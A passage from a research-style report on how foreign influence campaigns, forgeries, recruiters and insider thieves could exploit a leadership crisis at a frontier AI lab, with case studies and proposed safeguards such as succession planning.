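The evidence that the users came from China is fairly good. They wrote in Simplified Chinese and used software that hid their location, since OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. They asked for assessments of how the public might react to protests, school bullying and police incidents, using terms common in China's public security system. One described the social media accounts as a "water army", a Chinese expression for coordinated accounts that flood a website with comments. OpenAI concluded that the users were likely in China and likely serving the Communist Party's interests, but it could not tell which institution they worked for.

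The connection between the two sets of X accounts is less direct. None of the accounts that complained of stolen data appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI relied on how they behaved. Some of them reposted a ChatGPT-written claim that American intelligence agencies were hacking mobile networks. Accounts from both sets also quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025, had few or no followers, and appeared to be fake.

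OpenAI calls both connections likely. If each had a hypothetical 80% chance of being right and the two were independent, the chance that both were right would be 64%. That is a good reason to suspect a Chinese operation, but another explanation is still quite possible.

Some readers of OpenAI's report were more certain than OpenAI was about the Chinese government's role in the campaigns. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, states that the operators were working "on behalf of Beijing". CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI had not directly attributed the campaigns to the Chinese government.

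OpenAI also found it notable that the posts about stolen data followed Trump's announcement of an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a Communist Party meeting that made AI a higher priority. The timing is weak evidence, because the US and China have disputes so often that a campaign in almost any month would follow one.

### Did anyone notice?

Hardly anyone did. Most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI found no sign that a genuine account with a large following had repeated the story about stolen data, or that it had spread beyond X. The company put the campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo had devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories by how far an operation has spread:

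| Category | What researchers can observe |
| --- | --- |
| One | The posts stay in one community on one platform |
| Two | They reach several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| Three | They reach several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream news media repeat them |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat them |
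| Six | They lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or they call for violence |

The scale is useful because researchers can apply it as soon as they find an operation, without knowing what the operators wanted. But it mostly measures how far a message spreads, and some operations don't need to reach many people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and cites a 2025 case in which Anthropic found clients paying for fake online personas that built relationships instead of seeking a large audience.

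In a governance crisis, the audience that matters might be seven directors or a few hundred of the lab's researchers. A forged email to three directors could change a vote, and studies that count public posts would not detect it.

OpenAI's June report also covers a campaign it named "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, often next to links to genuine news stories. One of their hashtags, #datacentersuccess, did not fit their message against data centres. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI rated the two campaigns One and Two. Nimmo said the debate over data centres had existed before the operators joined it.

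### The rare earths campaign of 2022

OpenAI compared the attack on its reputation to an earlier campaign against companies that mine rare earths, which are metals used in electronics, electric cars and missiles. China produced about 60% of the world's supply in 2021. The Australian company Lynas was the only large producer outside China, and it planned a processing plant in Texas with money from the Pentagon.

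In 2022, fake accounts began posing as Texans who were afraid of pollution from the plant. Mandiant, an American cybersecurity firm, linked them to DRAGONBRIDGE, its name for a network of thousands of accounts that had promoted Chinese political interests since 2019. Siddiqui (2022) reported for Reuters, in *Pro-China digital campaign targets mining firms*, that some of the accounts entered a public Facebook group for people concerned about the environment and alleged that Lynas and the US government would expose locals to radioactive contamination.

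The operators built on real safety concerns that people living near Lynas's refinery in Malaysia had raised in 2019, although several reviews found that the company complied with the rules. Zhang (2022), in *The CCP's information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas*, found an image that combined photographs of the real Malaysian protests with pictures of illnesses that had nothing to do with Lynas. Other accounts told investors not to buy the company's shares.

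The operators also followed company news. The Canadian firm Appia announced a new deposit on 1 June 2022, and USA Rare Earth announced a planned plant in Oklahoma on 9 June. Accounts attacked each company after its announcement, according to Industrial Cyber's *Chinese hackers use Dragonbridge campaign to target rare earth mining companies*. After Lynas disclosed a $120 million Pentagon contract that month, the accounts posted about the company more often. Operators who can respond to mining announcements could presumably also respond to the dismissal of a lab's chief executive.

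The campaign was poorly executed, though. CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining* reports that many accounts had similar creation dates and English-looking names followed by random characters. Some attacked the environmental writer Mark Lynas, who has no connection to the company. One invited people to a protest with a date three years in the past. Nobody demonstrated in Texas, so the operators passed off old photographs from Malaysia as pictures of a protest there.

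Zhang found a few signs that real people were paying attention. An account that followed investments posted about being shocked by the allegations, and a Facebook post collected 126 likes, though some or all of those may have been fake. He reported no effect on Lynas's share price. Lynas and Appia told Siddiqui they learned of the campaign from Mandiant, so it can't have done them much visible harm before then.

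The campaign continued after it was exposed. That August, Lynas's chief executive, Amanda Lacaze, said the company still saw and reported fake posts every day, according to The Japan Times (2022). Zhang connected the network to the Communist Party, while Mandiant said it lacked the data to name a specific actor. By 2025 Lynas was unsure whether it would build the Texas plant, but it had ordinary reasons for doubt, including a wastewater permit and the terms of future sales.

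### How could a campaign join a boardroom dispute?

No public evidence shows that a foreign state has run an influence operation against a frontier AI lab during a governance crisis, but the methods have been used in other cases.

An operator could amplify what unhappy employees are already writing. This is cheap and hard to detect, but it probably adds little to a dispute that is already widely known. Coxon's posts about Anthropic spread so widely that a few hundred accounts with no followers would have made no difference. Such accounts might matter more in a quieter dispute, where they could make a complaint from three people look like the opinion of a whole department.

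Forgery could do more damage because it adds new false material. The closest example at a lab is the staff letter that Musk shared in 2023 and OpenAI calls a hoax, though nobody has publicly tied it to a foreign state. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation that hid behind a fake think tank. The operation used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of its claims spread far enough to draw official denials, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Those claims were about international politics, but a fake memo from a lab's board would be no harder to write.

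Attackers could also impersonate insiders. Scammers took over Murati's X account in 2023 and the account of OpenAI's press office in September 2024, both times to advertise a fake cryptocurrency. Someone who controlled Murati's account on the weekend of Altman's dismissal could have falsely announced her resignation.

The effect of such a forgery would depend mostly on how close the company already was to breaking up. In the earlier example, an OpenAI employee gained by leaving only after about 578 colleagues had left. Once Microsoft promised to match employees' pay, that number fell to about 48. A forged list of 50 resignations would be useless before Microsoft's promise, but after it the list could be enough to persuade people that the company was finished, at least until the people on the list denied it.

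In November 2026 the advocacy group The Midas Project found fake accounts defending Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, after the *Financial Times* reported an alleged link between him and a Chinese spy. *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, an article in the group's publication Model Republic, describes dozens of accounts defending him over the next few days, six of them in nearly the same words. The Midas Project is one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025.

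The network had more than 400 accounts, mostly posing as Americans. For a year it had opposed limits on chip sales to China, and it had attacked Anthropic and Amodei, who want stricter limits. It also promoted one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests it works for several clients. Model Republic traces it to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Nvidia said it had tried and failed to find out who was behind the accounts. Nobody has shown who paid for them, and the Midas Project is a campaigning organisation with its own views on AI companies. But if its account is right, a lab's rivals and suppliers can benefit from a covert campaign even if they did not order it.

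### False news that did move prices

It would be easy to conclude from OpenAI and Lynas that such campaigns are harmless. Other companies have suffered large losses from false news, though usually for a short time:

| Company | False message | Effect | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emulex, August 2000 | A forged press release announced that the chief executive had resigned and past profits were wrong | Shares fell about 62%, or $2.2 billion | Most of it the same day |
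| United Airlines, September 2008 | A six-year-old story about its bankruptcy appeared online as if it were new | Shares fell as much as 76% | Closed about 11% down |
| Whitehaven Coal, January 2013 | A forged press release announced that a bank had withdrawn a A$1.2 billion loan | Shares fell about 9%, or A$314 million | The same day |
| Vinci, November 2016 | A forged press release announced false accounts and the dismissal of the finance director | Shares fell about 18%, or more than €6 billion | Closed about 4% down |
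| Metro Bank, May 2019 | Messages on WhatsApp warned that the bank was about to fail | Shares fell about 10%; customers queued to empty their safe deposit boxes | The bank raised £375 million that week |

None of the five is known to be the work of a state. A man who had bet against Emulex's shares forged its press release, an environmental activist forged Whitehaven's, and the United Airlines story was an accident. Hackers who supported the Syrian government did move a market in April 2013, when they took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The main American share index lost about $136 billion in value but recovered within minutes.

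Most of these messages appeared to come from a source people had reason to trust, such as the company, a bank or a news agency. They also made specific claims that would matter a great deal if true. The DRAGONBRIDGE accounts had neither advantage. Operators who want to hurt a lab would probably do better with one convincing fake press release than with a thousand accounts posing as Texans.

A quick recovery in the share price doesn't help people who sold at the bottom. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) found that United's shares stayed lower than expected for several trading days after everyone knew the story was old. Anthropic's investors now face a similar risk. The same percentage fall as Vinci's would briefly remove about $270 billion from Anthropic's late November value of about $1.5 trillion.

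### Why a company in crisis is easier to lie about

The same forged report is more believable during a governance crisis, because people judge a report partly by how likely its claim seemed beforehand. Suppose a report that a chief scientist has resigned is ten times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. In a quiet month, a reader might put the chance of a resignation at 1%. The report should raise that to about 9%, and the reader will probably wait for confirmation. During a boardroom fight, the same reader might start at 30%, and the same report should raise that to about 81%.

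A real weakness can make a rumour believable, as it did at Metro Bank. The bank had admitted a large accounting error in January 2019 and was trying to raise money when the rumour began to spread.

The other difference is how long a false report lasts. Vinci denied the forgery within minutes, although the forger had listed a false phone number for Vinci's real press officer. OpenAI would have found this much harder in November 2023. It had three chief executives in five days, its president had quit, and the board was saying almost nothing in public. If a forged letter had appeared that Sunday, the staff might not have believed the board's denial, and Altman could not have spoken for the company because he no longer worked there. A verified channel for announcements would help if people still trusted whoever controlled it.

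Customers could react as quickly as investors. Some of OpenAI's customers looked for another supplier that weekend in response to true news. A false report of stolen data could have a similar effect if it appeared while nobody at the company could answer credibly, even if OpenAI's security team disproved it the next day.

Forgeries can also make people doubt genuine news. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) studied investment websites after American regulators revealed that companies had paid for misleading articles on them. Investors then traded less on all the articles, including the genuine ones. At a lab, employees who had fallen for a forged memo might ignore a real one.

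### Does propaganda change anyone's mind?

Studies of foreign propaganda on social media have mostly found that it does little to persuade people. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) followed about 1,500 Americans during the 2016 election and found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and changes in attitudes or voting. One percent of them accounted for 70% of the exposure, and these were mostly committed Republicans. An earlier study of about 1,200 Twitter users by Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020) found no substantial effects either. Neither study can rule out small effects, but both make large ones unlikely.

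Propaganda can persuade people who read it. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), about 24% of Americans agreed with propaganda claims without reading an article. Agreement rose to 47% among those who read real foreign propaganda articles and almost 44% among those who read versions written by GPT-3, a very old OpenAI model. But the researchers gave participants the articles, which people may not read outside an experiment, and any change in opinion may not last a month.

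The main difficulty for an operator is therefore getting attention. AI has made good text easy to produce, but strangers are no more interested in an account with no followers than they were before. The disinformation researcher DiResta (2026) likewise writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but whether they influence public opinion is still unclear.

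A governance crisis removes part of this difficulty, since employees, reporters and investors are all searching for news. The forger only needs to make a few people believe a false claim long enough to sell shares, sign a letter or call a recruiter, which doesn't require changing their political opinions. Election studies are of little use here, and the corporate hoaxes are probably a better guide, although nobody has counted the ones that failed and people remember the ones that worked.

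### Who gains from calling critics foreign?

OpenAI was both the target and the investigator in the "Tech and Tariffs" case. Only its staff can see what the banned users typed, so outsiders can't verify its description. It also wants to build data centres, which makes it "not a neutral party", as CyberScoop put it. OpenAI's low estimate of the campaigns' effect makes the report more credible, because a company that only wanted to alarm people would have claimed a larger effect. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to say that nobody believed the story about stolen data.

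Critics are more worried about how others use such findings. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called foreign interference "a convenient narrative" for technology companies that face local opposition. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned in Utah, claimed that two local organisations were working for the Chinese government. One of them had annual revenue of about $200,000, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). Richards (2026) reported in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and that he now faces a defamation suit.

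Richards also examined a report in which Alethea, a company that sells threat analysis, warns that foreign activity could lead to stalled permits and abandoned projects. But most of the report's examples are of foreign accounts or state media reposting accurate work by American journalists, and Alethea told him that it had not tried to measure the effect of this activity.

Other companies have also published small numbers. In August 2026, X said that about 200 of the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts it had identified, or 0.1%, were posting about AI and energy. Even this figure comes from a company whose owner, Musk, has an AI business that depends on data centres, as *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) pointed out. A survey that month found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from the spring. *I'm very skeptical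 that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) argues that ordinary local politics and American media coverage explain this opposition far better than a few ineffective accounts do. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR "We haven't found much" in a story republished by Michigan Public.

The critics are right about the effect, as far as anyone can measure it. Their case is weaker if they conclude that nobody is trying, since OpenAI and Mandiant both found operators who put real effort into hiding their identities. Companies and platforms can remove fake accounts like these without treating people who share their views as suspects.

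Frontier labs may be tempted to do otherwise. OpenAI has already demanded private messages from nonprofits because it suspected Musk was behind the groups, and a suspicion of foreign influence would be even more damaging to a small group or a dissenting employee. If Chinese accounts had reposted Coxon's criticism of Anthropic, X would have had good reason to remove those accounts, but several of his former colleagues would still have thought his criticism was broadly accurate.

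## Do spies and thieves target staff who are leaving or angry?

To copy a lab's model weights, a foreign state has to break into the lab's computers or find a willing or careless employee. Security specialists call the second danger an insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access will steal or leak information or sabotage systems. A governance crisis may leave a lab with more staff who are angry, about to leave or worried about their jobs. The best evidence that intelligence services look for this kind of upheaval comes from the US government, which cut its workforce sharply in 2025.

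### Recruiting dismissed federal workers

*Russia and China are attempting to recruit disgruntled federal employees* (Bertrand, Lillis and Cohen, CNN, February 2025) reported that both countries had told their intelligence services to recruit more Americans in national security jobs, especially people who had just lost those jobs or expected to. Its sources were four people who knew the intelligence and a partly redacted document from the Navy's criminal investigators. According to the document, American agencies had "high confidence" in this assessment. One foreign officer had told an agent to create a company page on LinkedIn, advertise a job there and pursue federal employees who had marked themselves as open to work.

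The four people were unnamed, but the document is probably genuine, because a Navy spokesman told Ma that investigators were looking into the leak (*Foreign adversaries are seeking federal workers angry about Trump's layoffs*, 2025). The report is good evidence of what the two countries were trying to do, but it does not show that they recruited anyone.

FDD, a Washington think tank, found a probable example through a Craigslist advertisement titled "Job Opportunities for Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees". It was posted on the site's Washington page on 6 February 2025, 17 days after President Trump took office. FDD (2025) followed the link to a supposed consulting firm in Singapore, then found a network of related websites, LinkedIn pages and job advertisements. ASIS International's *DOGE Danger* lists four fake firms in the network and names Smiao Intelligence, the Chinese company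 that FDD thinks created them.

The firms claimed to be in different countries, but technical features of their websites pointed to a single operator in China, as FDD's Max Lesser explained in Computer Weekly's *Chinese cyber spooks lure laid-off US government workers*. It is less certain who that operator worked for. FDD inferred a link to Chinese intelligence partly because the methods resembled those of earlier Chinese operations.

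In September 2025, FDD (2025) described a second set of fake firms that had started operating more than three years earlier, long before the layoffs. One of them later offered to pay a former senior State Department official for an analysis of American plans for Venezuela, weeks before American forces captured the country's president, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* (2026). The official recognised the danger and told reporters.

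By early 2026 Lesser had found more than 100 related websites, but he did not know how many people they had fooled. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* counted at least five American criminal cases in 2025 against current or former government personnel accused of passing information to foreign intelligence services, compared with one or two in a typical recent year. The layoffs may not explain the increase, because several of the alleged crimes began in 2024 or even 2022. Prosecutors may also have been trying harder to bring such cases.

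The evidence suggests that the recruiters are always active and adjust their advertisements when many people suddenly need jobs. They responded to the layoffs within weeks. OpenAI's 2023 crisis lasted only five days, but resentment among a lab's staff could last much longer.

### Would this work on AI researchers?

There is a little evidence that the same recruiters are interested in AI. Voice for Tibet's *Need a Job?*, which draws on FDD's May memo, reports that the first network also targeted AI researchers around the world. According to the law firm Steptoe, Roman Rozhavsky, who leads FBI counterintelligence, has warned that fake consultancies often ask first for a harmless research paper and later for classified data or company secrets. None of these sources identifies a frontier lab employee who accepted such an offer.

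The US Army has warned its personnel about offers such as $1,000 for a two-page paper. That might tempt a civil servant who has just been dismissed, but not a leading AI researcher with several job offers worth millions. Contractors and office staff at a lab are probably better targets, since they earn much less and some have useful access. A recruiter might also appeal to a researcher's politics or threaten their relatives abroad.

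The closest parallel to a revolt at a lab came in the spring of 2025, when most of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists, resigned. ASIS International, citing the journalist Kim Zetter, reports that a military officer from the United Arab Emirates offered to hire all of the technologists, about 30 people, to work on his country's military AI plans. He made the offer at a meeting he had arranged through official channels.

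This was much like Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023, except that it came from a foreign government. None of the employees Zetter interviewed planned to accept. One was uncomfortable working for any foreign government, particularly one without democratic values. A lab's researchers might react the same way, but an open offer like this is often legal, and a foreign state needs only a few people to accept.

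### How often do people steal when they resign?

Research on known cases suggests that thefts of company secrets cluster around resignations. *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Shaw and Stock, 2011), a review of earlier studies, reports that more than half of the thieves stole within a month of leaving. About 65% had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company, and outsiders who wanted the data had recruited about 20%. Symantec, a security company that sold software to prevent such thefts, published the review.

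If half of all thefts happen in an employee's last month, and a typical thief works at a company for two years, the other half is spread over 23 months. The last month is therefore 23 times as risky as an average earlier one.

This does not mean that most people who leave are thieves. If a lab loses 150 employees a year and one of them steals something important, fewer than 1% of leavers are thieves. Surveys give much higher figures because they count almost anything an employee takes. In the Ponemon Institute's *Data Loss Risks During Downsizing* (2009), another study that Symantec paid for, 59% of 945 Americans who had recently left a job admitted keeping company data. Much of this was probably email lists and similar records, which are far less valuable than model weights.

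Ambition seems to explain more thefts than anger does. *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak, 2012), which draws on hundreds of insider crimes studied by its authors at Carnegie Mellon University, found that very few people stole intellectual property to sell it. Most of them took it for a new job, their own business or an organisation abroad.

*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) describes two patterns of theft, based on 48 cases. In one, an employee takes work he helped create and feels he owns. In the other, a leader persuades colleagues to help him take a whole product, because no single person has access to all of it. A crisis in which teams leave together could plausibly encourage the second kind of theft, though the study did not test this.

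Anger matters more in sabotage than in theft. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski et al., 2005), a joint project of Carnegie Mellon and the US Secret Service, examined 49 cases of sabotage by insiders. About 85% of the saboteurs had a grievance, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases. Former employees or contractors carried out 59% of the attacks. An angry researcher may therefore be more likely to damage a lab's systems than to give its secrets to a competitor.

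Spies have mixed motives. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) studied 173 Americans and found that money was the most common motive over the whole period from 1947, but that loyalty to another country or cause had become more common since 1990. Holden Triplett, a former White House counterintelligence director, told Bertrand and colleagues that employees who feel mistreated have been much more likely to disclose sensitive information.

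All of these studies include only people who were caught, so they would miss a careful thief who stayed at the company for years, as well as most successful spies. The samples are also old, and hardly any of the people in them worked on AI.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The most important criminal case about AI secrets only partly fits the pattern. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began stealing files three years later, while a young Chinese company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). By April 2023 he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account. The pages described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large AI models, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

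Ding hid from Google his connections to two Chinese companies. He discussed becoming chief technology officer of the first, and in 2023 he founded the second, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google began investigating in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload. Ding signed a statement about deleting files but did not mention his earlier transfers, according to DTEX's *What the Google AI theft case reveals about Chinese talent plans* (2026). DTEX, which sells tools for detecting insider threats, adds that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office on three days when he was in China meeting investors. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Extra checks on departing employees might have caught that download, but the files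 had left Google's network long before.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that his actions would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the seven espionage counts because the evidence was too weak. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

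The seven theft convictions stand. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding was appealing in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

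That month the US government also sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, which *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) described as tied to Ding. *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (China Money Network, 2026) still called him a convicted economic spy two months after his acquittal on the economic espionage counts.

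Ding's case did not involve a governance crisis. He began uploading files about eight months before Alphabet's job cuts of January 2023. He seems to have wanted money and the chance to run a company, and nobody has shown that he was angry with Google.

### xAI and its former engineer

The accusations against Xuechen Li fit the research better. He joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reports xAI's allegation that he copied confidential data to a personal system on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI also claims Li had just sold about $7 million of its shares and later admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present.

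In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. She also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its files were gone. Li's lawyer accepted that she would issue an order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The temporary order protects the files while the case continues but does not decide whether Li stole them, so the theft is still only alleged.

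Lin has also twice dismissed xAI's separate case against OpenAI. xAI first pointed to eight employees who had moved to OpenAI around the same time, but this did not show misconduct by OpenAI. xAI then added details of how OpenAI had recruited Li. Lin held that asking a candidate about past projects is routine in hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She did not let xAI amend its complaint again, and xAI appealed in July.

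xAI was less settled than Google had been. Its finance chief left around the same time as Li, and a co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, left in August 2025. In its defence, OpenAI (2025) denied improperly encouraging xAI's staff to leave and described them as fleeing the company. But Musk's control of xAI was never in doubt, and xAI does not claim that Li took advantage of any confusion among its leaders. If its allegations are true, he was an ordinary employee changing jobs.

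### Security while nobody is clearly in charge

No public evidence shows that a spy or thief has used a governance crisis at a frontier lab to steal anything. The idea that a leadership vacuum weakens a lab's security is therefore an inference, but cases at other organisations make parts of it plausible.

Staff may not know whose approval counts during a governance crisis. A responsible manager should approve everyone who has access to a lab's most sensitive files, but a request can look normal even if the person making it has just lost the authority to do so. During OpenAI's crisis, most of the staff wanted to follow Sam Altman, the chief executive the board had dismissed. The company still enforced at least one rule, giving Altman a visitor's badge when he returned to the office that weekend to negotiate. He posted a photograph of himself wearing it.

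Something similar happened at Twitter after Musk bought it. The heads of security, privacy and compliance all resigned in November 2022, about two weeks after the sale. Musk then told staff to give an outside writer "full access to everything at Twitter", according to a 2024 letter from Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Longtime security employees feared that this would break a legal order protecting users' data, so they had colleagues look up information for the writer instead. Musk's ownership was not in dispute, but the episode shows how much can depend on a few experienced people who stay and are willing to object.

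A lab may also be slow to close the accounts of people who have left. In the Ponemon survey, 24% of respondents could still reach their former employer's systems after leaving, even though the employer was usually not in crisis. The hypothetical lab that loses 150 people a year closes about three people's accounts in a normal week. If 150 people left in one week, its security staff would have a year's worth of departures to process, and some of those staff might be leaving too.

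Acting too quickly can do as much damage as acting too slowly, because leaders in a hurry can easily forget to check who has access to what. Bertrand and colleagues reported that the CIA, complying with an order to shrink the federal workforce, used an unclassified email system to send the White House a list of its recent hires, including officers preparing to work under cover. Ma describes how the Energy Department dismissed nuclear weapons specialists, then tried to call them back because of the secrets they knew.

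Distraction among a lab's security staff is harder to document. They would be reading the same news as everyone else and wondering about their own jobs. They would also find unusual downloads harder to interpret, since many innocent employees might be saving personal files in case they had to leave.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had a particular reason to copy more than that, because they expected to continue the same work at Microsoft within days. Someone in that position might take code or notes without feeling like a thief, much as in the first pattern Moore and colleagues described. Nobody has shown that any OpenAI employee did so.

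Employees also expect calls from recruiters during a crisis. A generous offer from an unknown consulting firm might normally seem odd, but a researcher who has just signed a letter threatening to resign may get ten such messages in a day, most of them from real companies. A fake recruiter would be harder to notice among them and could ask about the researcher's current work, as real recruiters do. The fake consultancies tried roughly this with federal workers, but no known case has involved a lab in crisis.

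### Can labs keep out a capable state anyway?

These weaknesses would matter most if labs were otherwise secure against foreign intelligence services. They probably aren't. The most detailed public assessment is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five levels of security:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
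| --- | --- |
| One | Amateurs |
| Two | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| Three | Criminal gangs and malicious insiders |
| Four | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| Five | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues concluded that level five was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its models in May 2025, it did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Labs have probably improved their security since then, but attackers have also become more capable. According to DTEX, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in 2026 that AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months.

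Past break-ins also show that attackers do not need a governance crisis. In early 2023, months before the board dismissed Altman, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions, as Metz (2024) reported in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI built its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual, and a state could presumably have done at least as well.

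Russian state hackers broke into Microsoft in late November 2023, within about a week of Altman's return to OpenAI, and read senior executives' emails. The timing alone doesn't show that the two events were connected. Microsoft said the hackers were initially looking for what the company knew about them, and they got in through an old test account with a weak password.

A state may be able to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer uses ordinary accounts to collect a better model's answers, then trains its own model on them. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale and has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The copy is usually worse than the original. Distillation works equally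 well whether or not the lab's directors are in conflict.

A capable intelligence service can also spend years getting to know an employee, or try to place its own person in a job. Rozhavsky has warned that some foreign actors already get remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities. A service with good access may prefer a lab to stay calm, since a crisis could lead to new security checks or persuade its source to leave.

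A crisis probably helps less capable attackers more than capable ones, because they need someone to make a mistake. It might also help a state that has been trying to recruit an employee, if the employee loses faith in the lab. Such recruitment would be very hard to detect, and investigators might not connect it with the crisis even if they discovered it years later.

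## Which safeguards reduce the exposure, and what do they cost?

A lab can prepare for a leadership dispute so that outsiders have less time and fewer opportunities to exploit it, though it can't stop competitors from making job offers or foreign intelligence services from looking for unhappy employees. Most of the preparations cost little money, but they usually burden particular people, who are often the ones who would have to approve them.

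### A successor and a rehearsed plan

A quick handover gives competitors less time to recruit staff and customers. Celentano and Mello (2024), in *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?*, studied large American companies from 1998 to 2018. About 3% of these companies forced out their chief executive in a given year. At the same rate, one of the five leading AI labs would do so about every seven years. Founders are harder to remove, so forced departures at the labs are probably rarer than that.

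Profits fell much less around a dismissal at companies with a succession plan, especially if the new chief executive came from inside. Using a statistical model of how boards learn and decide, Celentano and Mello estimated that a plan cuts the cost of replacing a chief executive by up to a third and makes the board's first assessment of an internal successor about 25% more accurate. Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li (2022), in *CEO Succession Roulette*, also found that companies with plans faced less uncertainty around a change of leader.

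None of this proves that the plans caused the better results. Celentano and Mello counted a company as having a plan if its filings mentioned one, so they couldn't tell a careful plan from boilerplate. *Does CEO Succession Planning Disclosure Create Shareholder Value?* (McConnell and Qi, 2022) points out that perhaps only companies that expected to benefit made plans and told their shareholders.

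Adopting a CEO succession plan did not reduce profits, yet only about a third of the companies studied had one at any given time. Celentano and Mello estimate that boards behave as if a plan cost 4% of the company's assets. They think this cost is mostly personal, because directors have to do extra work for no extra pay and the chief executive may conclude that they want a replacement. Having many independent directors did not seem to help, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Do So Many Firms Lack CEO Succession Plans?* (2024).

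A succession plan can fail if the successor doesn't support the dismissal. OpenAI's board had chosen Murati to replace Altman before dismissing him, but within two days she wanted him back. A rehearsal would have tested whether she would stay if the staff objected, and settled who would call Microsoft and what the directors would tell employees. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

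No frontier lab appears to have published a plan for removing its chief executive, which is unsurprising because competitors could read it. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have guidelines on management succession, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not.

### Directors with ties to competitors

Conflict rules make it harder for a competitor to learn a lab's secrets or influence its decisions through a director. They usually require directors to disclose any interest in a competitor, supplier or customer, and to stay out of decisions that affect that company.

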